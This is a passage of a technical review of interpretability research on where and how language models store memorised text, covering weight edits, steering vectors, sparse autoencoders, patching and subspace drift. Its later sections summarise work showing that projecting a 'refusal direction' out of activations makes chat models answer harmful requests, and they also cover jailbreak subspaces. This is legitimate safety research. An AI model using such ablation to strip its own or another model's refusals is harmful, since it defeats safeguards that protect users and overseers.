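Giving each memorised text its own direction would be the simplest way to keep the texts apart, but a model that has memorised 50,000 texts would then need 50,000 directions in a space with perhaps 4,096 dimensions.

### Storing more examples than there are dimensions

A network can use more directions than it has dimensions if the directions overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They studied it for features, which many inputs share, using unlimited data and very small networks trained to compress a long list of numbers into a few and then rebuild the list. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on limited datasets in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*. With little data, the network stored individual training examples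 in superposition, and with more data it stored features instead. The transition coincided with double descent, in which the error on new data rises before it falls again.

For instance, two dimensions are enough to tell five examples apart. Suppose each example has its own direction in a plane, with the directions spaced 72 degrees apart. An activation of length one along one of them has a value of 1 on that direction, 0.31 on its two neighbours and −0.81 on the other two. If a later layer subtracts 0.31 from every value and sets negative results to zero, the right direction keeps a value of 0.69 and the others are all zero.

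The scheme fails if two examples are active together. Adding the directions at 0 and 144 degrees gives a value of 0.19 on each of them but 0.62 on the direction at 72 degrees. After the subtraction, only the direction at 72 degrees is left, and it belongs to an example that wasn't active. Training examples don't occur together as features often do, so they suit superposition particularly well. A LessWrong discussion of the paper makes the same point, that a feature present in only one data point is as rare as a feature can be.

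Directions in a high-dimensional space can overlap very little. For 50,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the chance that every pair has a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1 is more than 80%. In 8,192 dimensions, that chance is still more than 80% for over a billion random directions.

If memorised texts used directions like these, no small subspace could contain them. The 50,000 directions span all 4,096 dimensions, and their effective rank is about 3,800. A researcher could still find a low-rank subspace if the texts' directions also shared a component, as in the earlier example of ten directions with a cosine of 0.6, where each direction combined a shared part with a part of its own.

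Language models both memorise and generalise, so they may not fit either of the toy networks' two regimes. According to the LessWrong discussion, Adam Jermyn found that directions for single examples and directions for general features can coexist when the training data contain repeats. *More findings on memorization and double descent* reports double descent in three settings modelled on parts of a transformer, including the final step from the residual stream to the vocabulary. A text is also more complicated than a toy example because the model computes a new activation at every token, so a text's "direction" would have to mean something narrower, such as a direction at the last token of the prompt that leads the model to reproduce the rest.

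### How much text one vector can trigger

In 2024, researchers tested how much text one such direction can trigger. They were developing ReFT, a method for adapting a language model by learning small changes to its activations while leaving its weights alone. For LLaMA-1 7B, they learned a unit vector r and a number b, 4,097 numbers in all. At one layer, at the last token of the prompt, they replaced the activation h with

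h + (b − r·h)r,

which sets the activation's value on r to b. They trained r and b to make the model produce the opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* after an arbitrary prompt.

For most layers, the model then produced 2,048 tokens of the book without a mistake. A larger model, LLaMA-1 13B, produced up to 2,560. Both models did much worse when the researchers scrambled the order of the words, and they reproduced only about 128 random tokens. These figures may be too low because the researchers did not tune the training settings.

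The gap between 2,048 book tokens and 128 random tokens suggests that most of the book text did not come from the vector. LLaMA-1 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a random token carries about 15 bits of information and 128 carry about 1,900. At the same rate, 2,048 tokens would need about 31,000 bits. The model presumably supplied the difference from its weights, partly because English is predictable and partly because the book was very likely in its training data.

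The vector may therefore help the model retrieve the text rather than contain the text itself. It also doesn't show where the model stores the text, because the researchers searched for any vector that would produce the right output, and the search succeeded even for 128 random tokens that the model had not stored. LLaMA-1 might never use r when it recites the book normally. To test this, researchers could prompt the model with the book's real opening, check whether the activation's value on r is close to b, and see whether removing r stops the recitation.

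A second test makes it even harder to match one direction with one text. The researchers trained a single vector to make the model produce a different random token for each of many prompts, which differed only in an identification number. This worked for up to 256 prompts. Since the vector was the same for every prompt, the number must have determined which token the model produced.

### Sharp for one text, flat on average

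The weights also provide evidence about individual texts. The loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, and its curvature along a direction in weight space measures how sharply it bends upwards as the weights move that way. Earlier research had found that each memorised example has sharp directions, along which a small change to the weights sharply increases the loss on that example. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, argue that these directions differ between examples and therefore look flat when the curvature is averaged over many examples.

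Suppose a model has memorised 100 texts. Each text has a curvature of 50 along its own private direction and 2 along a direction that all the texts share. Averaged over the texts, the curvature is 2 along the shared direction but 50/100 = 0.5 along each private one. Each private direction is therefore four times flatter than the shared one in the average, although it is 25 times sharper for its own text.

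The full table of curvatures has a row for every weight, so nobody can compute it for a large language model. Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC, which treats each weight matrix W separately. They ran the model on about 20 million tokens and recorded the activation a that entered W and the gradient g at its output, which measures how the loss responds to small changes there. Averaging aaᵀ and ggᵀ over the tokens gave two matrices, A and G. Let v be an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, and u an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ. The rank-one matrix uvᵀ is then a direction in weight space with an approximate curvature of λμ. Applied to an activation h, it gives

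(uvᵀ)h = (v·h)u,

so it takes the activation's value on v and produces an output along u.

Any W is a weighted sum of such components. To edit the model, Merullo and colleagues rank the components by their curvature, λμ, keep the top ones that together account for a chosen share of the total, and delete the rest. For example, if the eigenvalues λ are 4 and 1 and the eigenvalues μ are 3 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. To keep 60% of the total, one would keep only the first.

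### What the edit removes

Merullo and colleagues applied the edit to layers 23 to 25 of OLMo 2 7B, keeping 60% of the curvature in two of the three matrices of each layer's MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately). They tested it on training texts the model could reproduce word for word and on famous historical quotations. They compared the edit with deleting the weakest components of an ordinary singular value decomposition, and with Balanced Subnet, a method from Sakarvadia and colleagues that uses a list of memorised texts to learn which individual weights to remove.

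| Method | Training texts still recited | Quotations still recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular value edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

Balanced Subnet learned from training texts and worked much less well on quotations, as expected if different memorised texts depend on different weights. The curvature edit suppressed both, although Merullo and colleagues used memorised texts only to choose the layers and settings. The model therefore seems to recite both kinds of text using components that matter little to most other text. The singular value edit did almost as well, so measuring curvature may not be needed to find these components. In the smaller OLMo 2 1B, however, the model still recited 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6%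 after the singular value edit.

This result doesn't mean that memorisation is low-rank, because the edit removes a long tail of weak components and the edited matrices still have full rank. The edit also leaves some memories partly intact. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the position of the prompt, the average length of text that the edited model reproduced exactly rose from 6.6 tokens to 13.3.

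The edit damaged other abilities too, though by very different amounts:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recitation | 3–16% |

Among facts, accuracy fell most on rare ones. It fell by 78% for naming a company's chief executive but barely changed for naming a country's largest city.

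In one GSM8K problem, the edited model reasoned in the same words as the original but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Hong and colleagues put GSM8K in their reasoning group, so this edit doesn't divide tasks the way their direction does. Merullo and colleagues can't say whether the model had memorised sums or whether precise calculation needs specialised weights that few other tasks use, so weak components may hold more than memorised text.

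### From weights back to activations

These results concern directions in weight space, and two texts can be far apart there even if their activations are similar. For a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is gaᵀ. For two tokens with activations a₁ and a₂ and output gradients g₁ and g₂, the cosine between their weight gradients is

cos(a₁, a₂) × cos(g₁, g₂).

If the activations have a cosine of 0.9 and the output gradients have a cosine of 0.1, the weight gradients have a cosine of 0.09. So directions in the weights can be almost perpendicular even when a single direction dominates the activations. But perpendicular activations always give perpendicular weight gradients.

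Merullo and colleagues made one direct measurement of activations, comparing how strongly memorised and other texts activate the eigenvectors v, which are directions in the space of activations entering the MLP. At layer 22, activation on the lowest-curvature half of these directions was 23.1% higher for memorised texts than for other texts. On the highest-curvature tenth, it was 26% higher for other texts. Memorised texts therefore tend to use less common directions, but half of the space is much too broad a region to show whether each text has its own direction.

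### Removing one example at a time

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested individual examples in networks small enough for them to compute each layer's Fisher information matrix exactly. This matrix, which K-FAC approximates, measures how sensitive the network's output is to changes along each direction in the weights. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. To the training data they added 500 images of random noise with random labels, which the network could only classify correctly by memorising them.

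They then kept only the part of one layer's weights along the leading eigenvectors of that layer's matrix. In the first layer, about 45 eigenvectors were enough for nearly the maximum accuracy on photographs, but the network classified under 30% of the noise images correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. The first layer of a standard ResNet-20 has 432 weights, so much of the memorised noise depends on the other 387 or so dimensions.

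In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as Bernstein and colleagues kept more eigenvectors, and they could not remove the noise images selectively at any point. They think that the network's representations of the two kinds have merged by that layer. A count of dimensions from one layer may therefore not apply to another.

The separation also depends on what the network memorises and on the data used to compute the matrix. In another experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. In a late layer, the memorised labels separated well from the correct ones only when the researchers computed the matrix from correctly labelled photographs. In the first layer, mislabelled photographs contributed in the same proportion to every eigenvector, whereas noise images had contributed mostly to the trailing ones.

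To target a single image, they computed a matrix from that image alone and removed its leading eigenvectors from the weights. Such a matrix has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, because the ten class probabilities add up to one, so each image has its own subspace of up to nine dimensions. Removing this subspace was more likely to make the network misclassify the image if it was noise than if it was an ordinary photograph.

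If memorised images had separate subspaces, removing one image's subspace should not affect the other images. This was almost true of the mislabelled photographs. After Bernstein and colleagues removed nine directions for one of them, the network still gave 99.8% of the mislabelled photographs their memorised labels. For noise images, removing one direction reduced accuracy on the whole set from 100% to 98.4%, and removing nine reduced it to 75.6%. Their subspaces may overlap because the images are all random noise, or the network's memorisation of them may be so fragile that many changes to the weights would disrupt it.

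Bernstein and colleagues also analysed a linear model of memorised labelling errors. Each example has r informative features and a "barcode" of d random numbers unrelated to its label. In a finite dataset, the barcodes happen to correlate with the errors, so a least-squares fit uses them to reproduce some of those errors. Deleting the barcode weights afterwards lowers the expected squared error on new examples by

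d / (n − r − d − 1)

times the variance of the label noise, where n is the number of training examples. With n = 1,000, r = 10 and d = 100, the reduction is 100/889, or 11% of the variance.

The deletion is harder when the barcodes are mixed with the features. Each barcode entry has a variance of 1, and an informative feature mixes with the barcodes if its variance is below 1 + √(d/(n − r)), which is 1.32 here. Deleting low-variance directions then removes useful information along with the errors. Something similar may have happened to arithmetic and rare facts in OLMo 2, though a linear model can't establish that.

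### The argument that memories are orthogonal

In *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, Chang and Khanna (2026) build separate directions into their definition of memorisation, which is fitting highly orthogonal components of the data, such as noise unrelated to the main signal. They analyse a small network trained on examples that each combine a common signal with independent random noise. In high dimensions, the noise in any two examples is almost perpendicular, so memorising it gives the examples different sharp directions.

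They measure this with a quantity called coherence. If Hᵢ is the curvature matrix of example i, they form a table with the entries

Sᵢⱼ = ‖Hᵢ^½ Hⱼ^½‖,

using the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), and divide the table's largest eigenvalue by the largest eigenvalue of any Hᵢ. If 100 examples have one equally sharp direction each, the coherence is 100 when those directions coincide and 1 when they are all perpendicular. Chang and Khanna prove that low coherence makes it easier for further training to move the model away from its current solution. Their theory therefore predicts that memorised examples are easier to forget.

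To test this, they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random noise added to the images, then trained it to forget a tenth of the images. After 400 steps, the loss on that tenth was 1.4 with a noise variance of 0.1, 2.4 with 0.3, and 5.5 with 0.5. The standard deviations were between 1.3 and 1.9, so only the noisiest case is clearly different from the others. The trend fits the prediction, but more noise could also make images easier to forget for other reasons.

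The theory assumes nearly orthogonal noise, so it can't show that a language model's memories are nearly orthogonal. Chang and Khanna acknowledge that verbatim memorisation in language models may involve additional mechanisms. Bernstein and colleagues' single-image results are a more direct test, and fit the idea well for mislabelled photographs but less well for noise images.

### Rare and frequent texts

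The answer may also differ between kinds of text. Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, investigated whether a text's geometry affects how easily a model memorises it. He treated each text's tokens as a cloud of points in BERT's activations and estimated the cloud's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways one can move within it.

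The estimate of intrinsic dimension uses the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a cloud of points with dimension D, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first with probability 2⁻ᴰ, which is 25% in two dimensions and 0.2% in nine. A passage from a privacy policy had an intrinsic dimension of 2.08, while a description of towns and wildlife around an African lake had one of 9.07.

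Arnold then tested whether models from the GPT-Neo family could recite the texts. Among texts with fewer than ten copies in the training data, all the models memorised low-dimensional texts more often. With ten to a hundred copies, the pattern was weaker in large models and slightly reversed in small ones. Above a hundred copies, dimension made almost no difference.

These dimensions measure how a text's tokens spread out in BERT, not how many directions GPT-Neo uses to store the text. A curved cloud of tokens can also span many more linear dimensions than its intrinsic dimension. Legal boilerplate is predictable, so part of the effect may arise because a model can complete such text without needing to memorise it, a confound that Cooper and colleagues found.

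Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, compare rare and frequent texts more directly. They call a memorised text "recited" if it appears more than five times in the training data and "recollected" if it appears up to five times. They studied 32 texts of each kind in Pythia models, along with unmemorised texts that were equally rare or frequent.

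At each saved checkpoint, they simulated a training step and estimated how much each part of the weight update changed the loss on a given text. If Φ is the gradient of that text's loss, averaged over the step, and u is the part of the update in question, the change is

−‖Φ‖ ‖u‖ cos(Φ, u).

A positive cosine means the update helps the model predict the text, and a negative one means the update makes the model forget it.

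In Pythia-1B, the cosine between a text's gradient and the update from the text itself was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited texts, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for the rest. The update from other training data had a negative cosine with the gradients of recited texts for most of training, and one near zero with those of recollected texts. Eichin and colleagues conclude that other training keeps overwriting the frequent, recited texts, so the model must be trained on them repeatedly. The rare, recollected texts lie in directions that other training barely affects.

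Rare texts are therefore better candidates for having their own directions in the weights. But the texts that Pythia had not memorised also had a cosine of around zero with other training, so a near-zero cosine isn't enough to make the model memorise a text. Each group of texts is also small, and Eichin and colleagues had to estimate part of the optimiser's state because the Pythia checkpoints don't include it.

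They also found evidence of a component that many texts share. Setting a very small share of the weights to zero stopped Pythia-1B from reciting the memorised texts and changed its loss on the others only slightly. In models with up to a billion parameters, disabling a single attention head (a part of a layer that passes information between tokens) was enough. They chose the weights using the same texts they tested them on, so it's unclear how well this would work on new ones. If it does work on new texts, then texts with separate directions in the weights may still depend on one component to begin or continue a recitation. An experiment that blocks this component could then make memorisation look simpler than it is.

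## What follows for interpreting a model

Researchers who have found a memorisation direction or subspace may go on to name the individual directions, look for them in a dictionary of features, treat the subspace as the mechanism behind recitation, or monitor it as training continues. Each of these steps needs its own evidence, and most of the relevant experiments so far concern other behaviours, especially refusal.

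### Naming the directions in a subspace

A subspace has no unique basis, so researchers need a further reason to interpret any one of its directions. Refusal is a useful comparison because researchers first described it as a single direction and later as multidimensional.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed the difference between chat models' mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Projecting this direction out of the activations at every layer made the models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse, and adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless requests.

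Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead used gradient descent to search for a refusal direction that meets three conditions: removing it makes the model answer harmful requests, adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it doesn't change the answers to harmless ones. The third condition reduced side effects. On Gemma 2 9B, projecting out the difference of means lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8, while projecting out the optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7. The first projection had apparently removed other things along with refusal.

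They then searched for whole regions of refusal directions. Given perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to b_N, the region they considered contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. This is a cone rather than a subspace, because it leaves out the opposite of each direction, which would work against refusal. In every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions controlled refusal. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the dimension rose, especially in smaller models.

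The vectors b₁ to b_N are the edges of the cone, and it would be a mistake to read them as five components of refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues note that the edges tend to stop working before the interior does. The search also starts from random vectors, so another run could end with different edges.

A cone with several dimensions can exist even if the model uses only one direction to decide whether to refuse. Suppose a later layer refuses whenever the sum of the activation's two entries exceeds 4. A harmful request gives (3, 3) and a harmless one gives (0, 0). Projecting out (1, 0) leaves (0, 3), whose sum is 3, so the model answers the harmful request. Projecting out (0, 1) has the same effect, and projecting out any direction between the two lowers the sum further. Adding five times any of these directions to (0, 0) makes the model refuse, and projecting one out of (0, 0) changes nothing.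 Every direction in a quarter of the plane therefore meets all three conditions, although the layer uses only the sum of the entries.

### Perpendicular directions that affect each other

Projecting out one of two perpendicular directions leaves the value on the other unchanged at that layer, but it can change the value at later layers, which compute their updates from the altered activation. Suppose the activation is (3, 3) and the next layer adds half of the first entry to the second, giving (3, 4.5). If a researcher sets the first entry to zero before that layer, the output is (0, 3), so the second entry is 3 instead of 4.5.

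Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in Gemma 2 2B. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means, removed each direction in turn, and measured the cosine between the remaining direction and the activation at every layer. In both cases the remaining direction became weaker in later layers.

They therefore propose a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent over a set of layers if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activation unchanged at every layer in the set. By penalising such changes in their search, they found several refusal directions that were nearly independent of the difference of means and of one another. Each new direction was less effective at making the model answer harmful requests, but still clearly better than a random one.

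In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these directions together worked better than removing one, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference of means. Removing several differences of means from different layers gave no such improvement. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms produce refusal. The example with the threshold of 4 suggests a weaker reading, in which the directions are separate inputs to a single decision. Removing one input leaves the other unchanged, and removing both lowers the sum more than removing one. Wollschläger and colleagues also acknowledge that they optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

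The same experiment would be useful for studying memorisation. Suppose a researcher thinks that one direction in a two-dimensional subspace represents licences and the other represents phone numbers. Removing the first should stop the model from reciting licences but not from reciting phone numbers, and it should leave the second direction's value unchanged in later layers. If removing either direction stops both kinds of recitation, the researcher has no reason to label them differently.

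### Looking for memorisation in a dictionary

Sparse autoencoders seem to avoid the problem of choosing a basis, because training one produces a particular set of directions. Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, used such directions to try to stop Gemma 2 9B from reciting the opening lines of 40 well-known novels. In each of 100 runs, they randomly chose a layer, one of the 131,072 autoencoder directions for that layer, and a steering strength between −100 and 100. They scored the output by the length of the longest sequence it shared with the true opening, in the same order but with gaps allowed.

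Strengths beyond 50 in either direction sharply reduced recitation. No particular entry stood out. Suri and colleagues conclude that any perturbation of this kind can reduce memorisation.

Suppressing recitation is weak evidence that a direction represents memorisation. Steering along a recitation direction should reduce recitation with one sign and preserve or strengthen it with the other, but in these tests both signs reduced it. Some of the directions plainly had nothing to do with memory. One responded to references to San Francisco, and steering along it led the model to answer a request for the opening of *Harry Potter* with a description of a chilly morning in San Francisco.

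The steering also damaged the model's writing. METEOR, a score for how closely a paraphrase matches a reference, fell from 33.6 to 21.9 when Suri and colleagues steered layer 31 and to 13.9 when they steered layer 9. The steered text had, on average, 1.9 times the perplexity of the unsteered text.

A specific entry for recitation might still exist, because the 100 random draws covered only about one in 3,900 of the roughly 393,000 entries in the three layers.

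Even a complete search could miss some of the effects of training, because an SAE doesn't reconstruct activations exactly. Suppose an activation is (2, 1, 4) and the dictionary has entries for the first and third axes only. The reconstruction is (2, 0, 4), and the residual (activation minus reconstruction) is (0, 1, 0). If training on a document shifts the second coordinate, a detector that receives only the reconstruction can't find the shift, and editing the two dictionary entries can't remove it.

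*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (ICML 2026) tests whether this happens in real models. It uses detectors to tell whether a document was in a model's fine-tuning data, so it concerns the training trace rather than recitation. One set of detectors used the SAE's reconstructions and another used the residuals. In controlled experiments on Pythia, detection was weaker from the reconstruction than from the original activation, but detectors recovered much of the lost signal from the residual. The residual also gave better detection than the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE, across six model families. Simple differences in vector norm, text length or vocabulary didn't explain the pattern, and a test with shuffled labels didn't reproduce it.

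A plausible explanation is that using one of an SAE's few active entries for a faint signal, or for one that differs from document to document, would barely reduce its training loss. The "dark subspace" may also not be low-dimensional, because an SAE uses different entries for different inputs, so its residuals can point in many directions. A detector's success doesn't show how many of those directions carry the trace.

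The result matters for anyone who edits SAE features to protect privacy. Suri and colleagues add a multiple of one dictionary direction to the activation, which leaves the original residual in place. So even if this steering stops a model from reciting a document, the model might still reveal that the document was in its training data.

### Changing behaviour through an unused path

Researchers can use methods such as distributed alignment search to search directly for a subspace that changes the model's behaviour, without relying on a dictionary. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, argue that such a search can find a subspace the model doesn't normally use.

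Their mathematical example is a network that takes a number x and returns it unchanged. Its hidden activation is h = (x, 0, x), and its output is

2h₂ + h₃.

The output does not depend on the first entry. The second entry could affect the output but never does, because it is always zero. The network passes x on through the third entry alone.

An input of 1 produces the activation (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 produces (5, 0, 5). Patching replaces part of the first activation with the matching part of the second. Patching the third entry gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected.

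Now suppose we patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The first activation's projection onto it is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the second's is (2.5, 2.5, 0). Subtracting the first projection and adding the second gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch works just as well, even though it doesn't change the third entry.

Patching along the diagonal changes the output because the direction combines two entries that would have no effect if patched separately. The first entry differs between the inputs but can't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected. The second can affect the output but doesn't differ between the inputs, so they call it dormant. The patch uses the difference in the first entry to change the second.

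They report the same problem in GPT-2 Small, which had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Patching a direction inside an MLP layer changed the model's answer, but most of the effect disappeared once they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero. A direction in the residual stream, where earlier research had traced the relevant information, kept more of its effect under the same test.

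The argument extends to methods that edit facts by changing weights. Let u be the activation that enters an MLP's output matrix W. Patching along a unit vector v adds some multiple c of v to u, so it adds cWv to the layer's output. The weight matrix

W + c(Wv)kᵀ / (k·u)

produces the same output for u, for any vector k with k·u ≠ 0. The added term has rank one, the kind of change that ROME (rank-one model editing) uses to make a model state a new fact. A patch through a dormant direction therefore corresponds to a rank-one edit that also works, even if the model doesn't store the fact in that layer. Makelov and colleagues offer this as an explanation for earlier findings that the layers where researchers locate a fact are often not the best ones to edit.

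A researcher could find a direction that makes a model replace Alice's phone number with Bob's without finding where the model stores either number. Likewise, the single vector that made LLaMA-1 recite *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* may not show where the model stores the text.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the definition is too broad, because even an intuitive and desirable explanation can count as an illusion under it. The example network bears this out. Its third entry, which seems to be the right answer, is also the sum of two perpendicular parts:

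(0, 0, 1) = (1, −1, 2)/3 + (−1, 1, 1)/3.

The first part is disconnected, because adding it to the activation changes the output by (2 × (−1) + 2)/3 = 0. The second is dormant, because every activation has the form (x, 0, x) and so has no component along it. Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions in GPT-2 to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The reply shows that splitting a direction into a disconnected part and a dormant part isn't enough to identify an illusion. But the original worry remains, since two quite different directions in the same small network pass the same patching test. To choose between them, a researcher needs to know something else about the network, such as which components normally carry the information.

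Researchers can check a direction by patching the whole component that contains it. If the first two entries in the example form one component, patching both gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. But patching a direction inside that component changed the output to 5, so the direction probably doesn't show what the component normally contributes. The same doubt applies if patching a direction in an MLP layer stops a model from reciting a text but patching the entire layer doesn't.

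### Drift during training

A subspace that describes one version of a model may not describe the next. Rupa and Andy's memorisation signature moved as they retrained the model, so they had to keep fitting new directions.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, studied drift in the weights. They trained a transformer with about 500,000 parameters on four digit-sequence tasks, such as copying and sorting. They then trained it on one task until it got much worse at another, and finally trained it on all four again for 100 steps. At each stage, they found the few directions in weight space that contained most of the variation in a task's gradients.

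The overlap between a task's subspace at the start of the recovery and 100 steps later was only 0.12 to 0.17, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1. Two random subspaces would overlap by about 0.00006, so the old and new subspaces were still related. Some of the drop from 1 may be sampling noise, because estimates from different batches would not overlap perfectly even at the same step.

But the drift also affected recovery. When the researchers restricted recovery to the subspace from its starting point, accuracy on the forgotten task reached only 0.10, compared with 0.30 without the restriction. When they repeated the experiment with low-rank adapters on GPT-2 and a smaller version of it, the original subspace contained about 15% of the total weight change during recovery, while the span of the first ten training steps contained 77%. The evidence for small subspaces is mixed in larger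 models. On Qwen-7B, the measured rank was about the same as for random vectors of equal length.

These are gradients for simple tasks, and the experiments don't test memorisation. They also concern weights, though changes in weights can produce structured changes in activations. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a single gradient step shifted the activations in a direction with a cosine of about 0.58 to a steering vector that Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko had separately computed from true and false statements. *OASIS* (2026), which presents a memory-saving training method, reports that the main subspace of a model's activations keeps moving throughout pretraining and fine-tuning, but it doesn't single out memorised texts either.

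Some subspaces should be more stable than others. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses a standard bound to explain why an SAE fits a model less and less well as further training shifts the activations. If the covariance matrix changes by Δ, the angles Θ between the old and new leading k-dimensional subspaces satisfy, roughly,

‖sin Θ‖ ≲ √k ‖Δ‖ / γ,

where γ is the gap between the kth eigenvalue and the next one, and the change is small compared with that gap.

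The same reasoning applies to the ten memorisation directions with pairwise cosines of 0.6, whose eigenvalues were 6.4 and nine times 0.4. For the shared direction, the gap is 6, so a change of size 0.3 would rotate it by at most about 3 degrees. For a two-dimensional subspace, the gap is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so the bound does not limit the rotation, and a tiny change could replace the second direction entirely. A researcher who monitors a subspace during training should therefore expect the directions with weakly separated eigenvalues to change first, even if the model has not changed in any important way.

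Directions may also change while the weights stay fixed. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, report this for directions that correspond to high-level concepts. A recitation direction fitted at the end of a 32-token prompt might therefore not work after the model has recited several pages.

### Overlap with other behaviours

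A memorisation subspace may also contain directions that the model uses for other purposes. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, examined this problem for refusal, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Their main experiment divided requests that a model should refuse into five categories, such as harmful, deceptive and copyright-related. They computed a two-dimensional subspace for each category, projected it out, and measured the change in the log-probability of "REFUSE" relative to "COMPLY" in each of the five categories.

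The table gives the average size of these changes and two measures of overlap between subspaces. For the last column, the researchers recomputed a category's subspace from resampled data.

| Model | Change in the same category | Change in other categories | Change with a random subspace | Overlap between categories | Overlap when refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 | 0.667 | 0.686 |
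| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 | 0.266 | 0.402 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 | 0.332 | 0.331 |

Removing one category's subspace affected the other categories almost as much as that category itself. Sharma and colleagues also found that the effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the subspace for deceptive requests strongly affected harmful and sexual requests, but removing the subspace for either of those affected deceptive requests much less. Overlap alone didn't predict the size of an effect well, but effects tended to be large when two subspaces overlapped and the removed one also lay close to the directions that separate refusing from complying.

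The last two columns should be interpreted cautiously because, in Llama and Mistral, a category's subspace resembled another category's about as much as it resembled a refitted version of itself. Each category had only about 60 training requests, so the subspaces may be too noisy to distinguish the categories. Some overlap was also likely because the researchers contrasted the same two instructions for every category, one to comply and one to follow safety policies strictly, and scored every category by the same choice between refusing and complying.

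Sharma and colleagues' comparison of ranks can help in choosing the size of a memorisation subspace. At one layer of Gemma-2-9B, a single direction changed its own category by 2.1 and the others by 1.2. Two dimensions changed them by 4.3 and 3.8, and three by 4.2 and 5.1, so the third dimension increased the side effects without strengthening the intended effect. The single direction's effect may have been weak partly because the researchers subtracted the mean difference before finding the principal components. Using the difference of means as the direction would have kept that information.

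Ponkshe, Shah and Singhal (2025) reach a similar conclusion about safety training in five Llama and Qwen models. They find that safety is entangled with the model's general learning instead of having directions of its own, and argue that this limits any defence that relies on a safety subspace.

Neither of these results is evidence about memorisation. Even the copyright category in Sharma and colleagues' experiment tests whether a model refuses a request for protected material, not whether it can reproduce the material. To test memorisation, researchers would need to remove a memorisation subspace and measure both recitation and unrelated abilities on new examples. They might well find side effects, since the weight edit that stopped OLMo 2 from reciting most memorised texts also made it worse at arithmetic and recalling rare facts.
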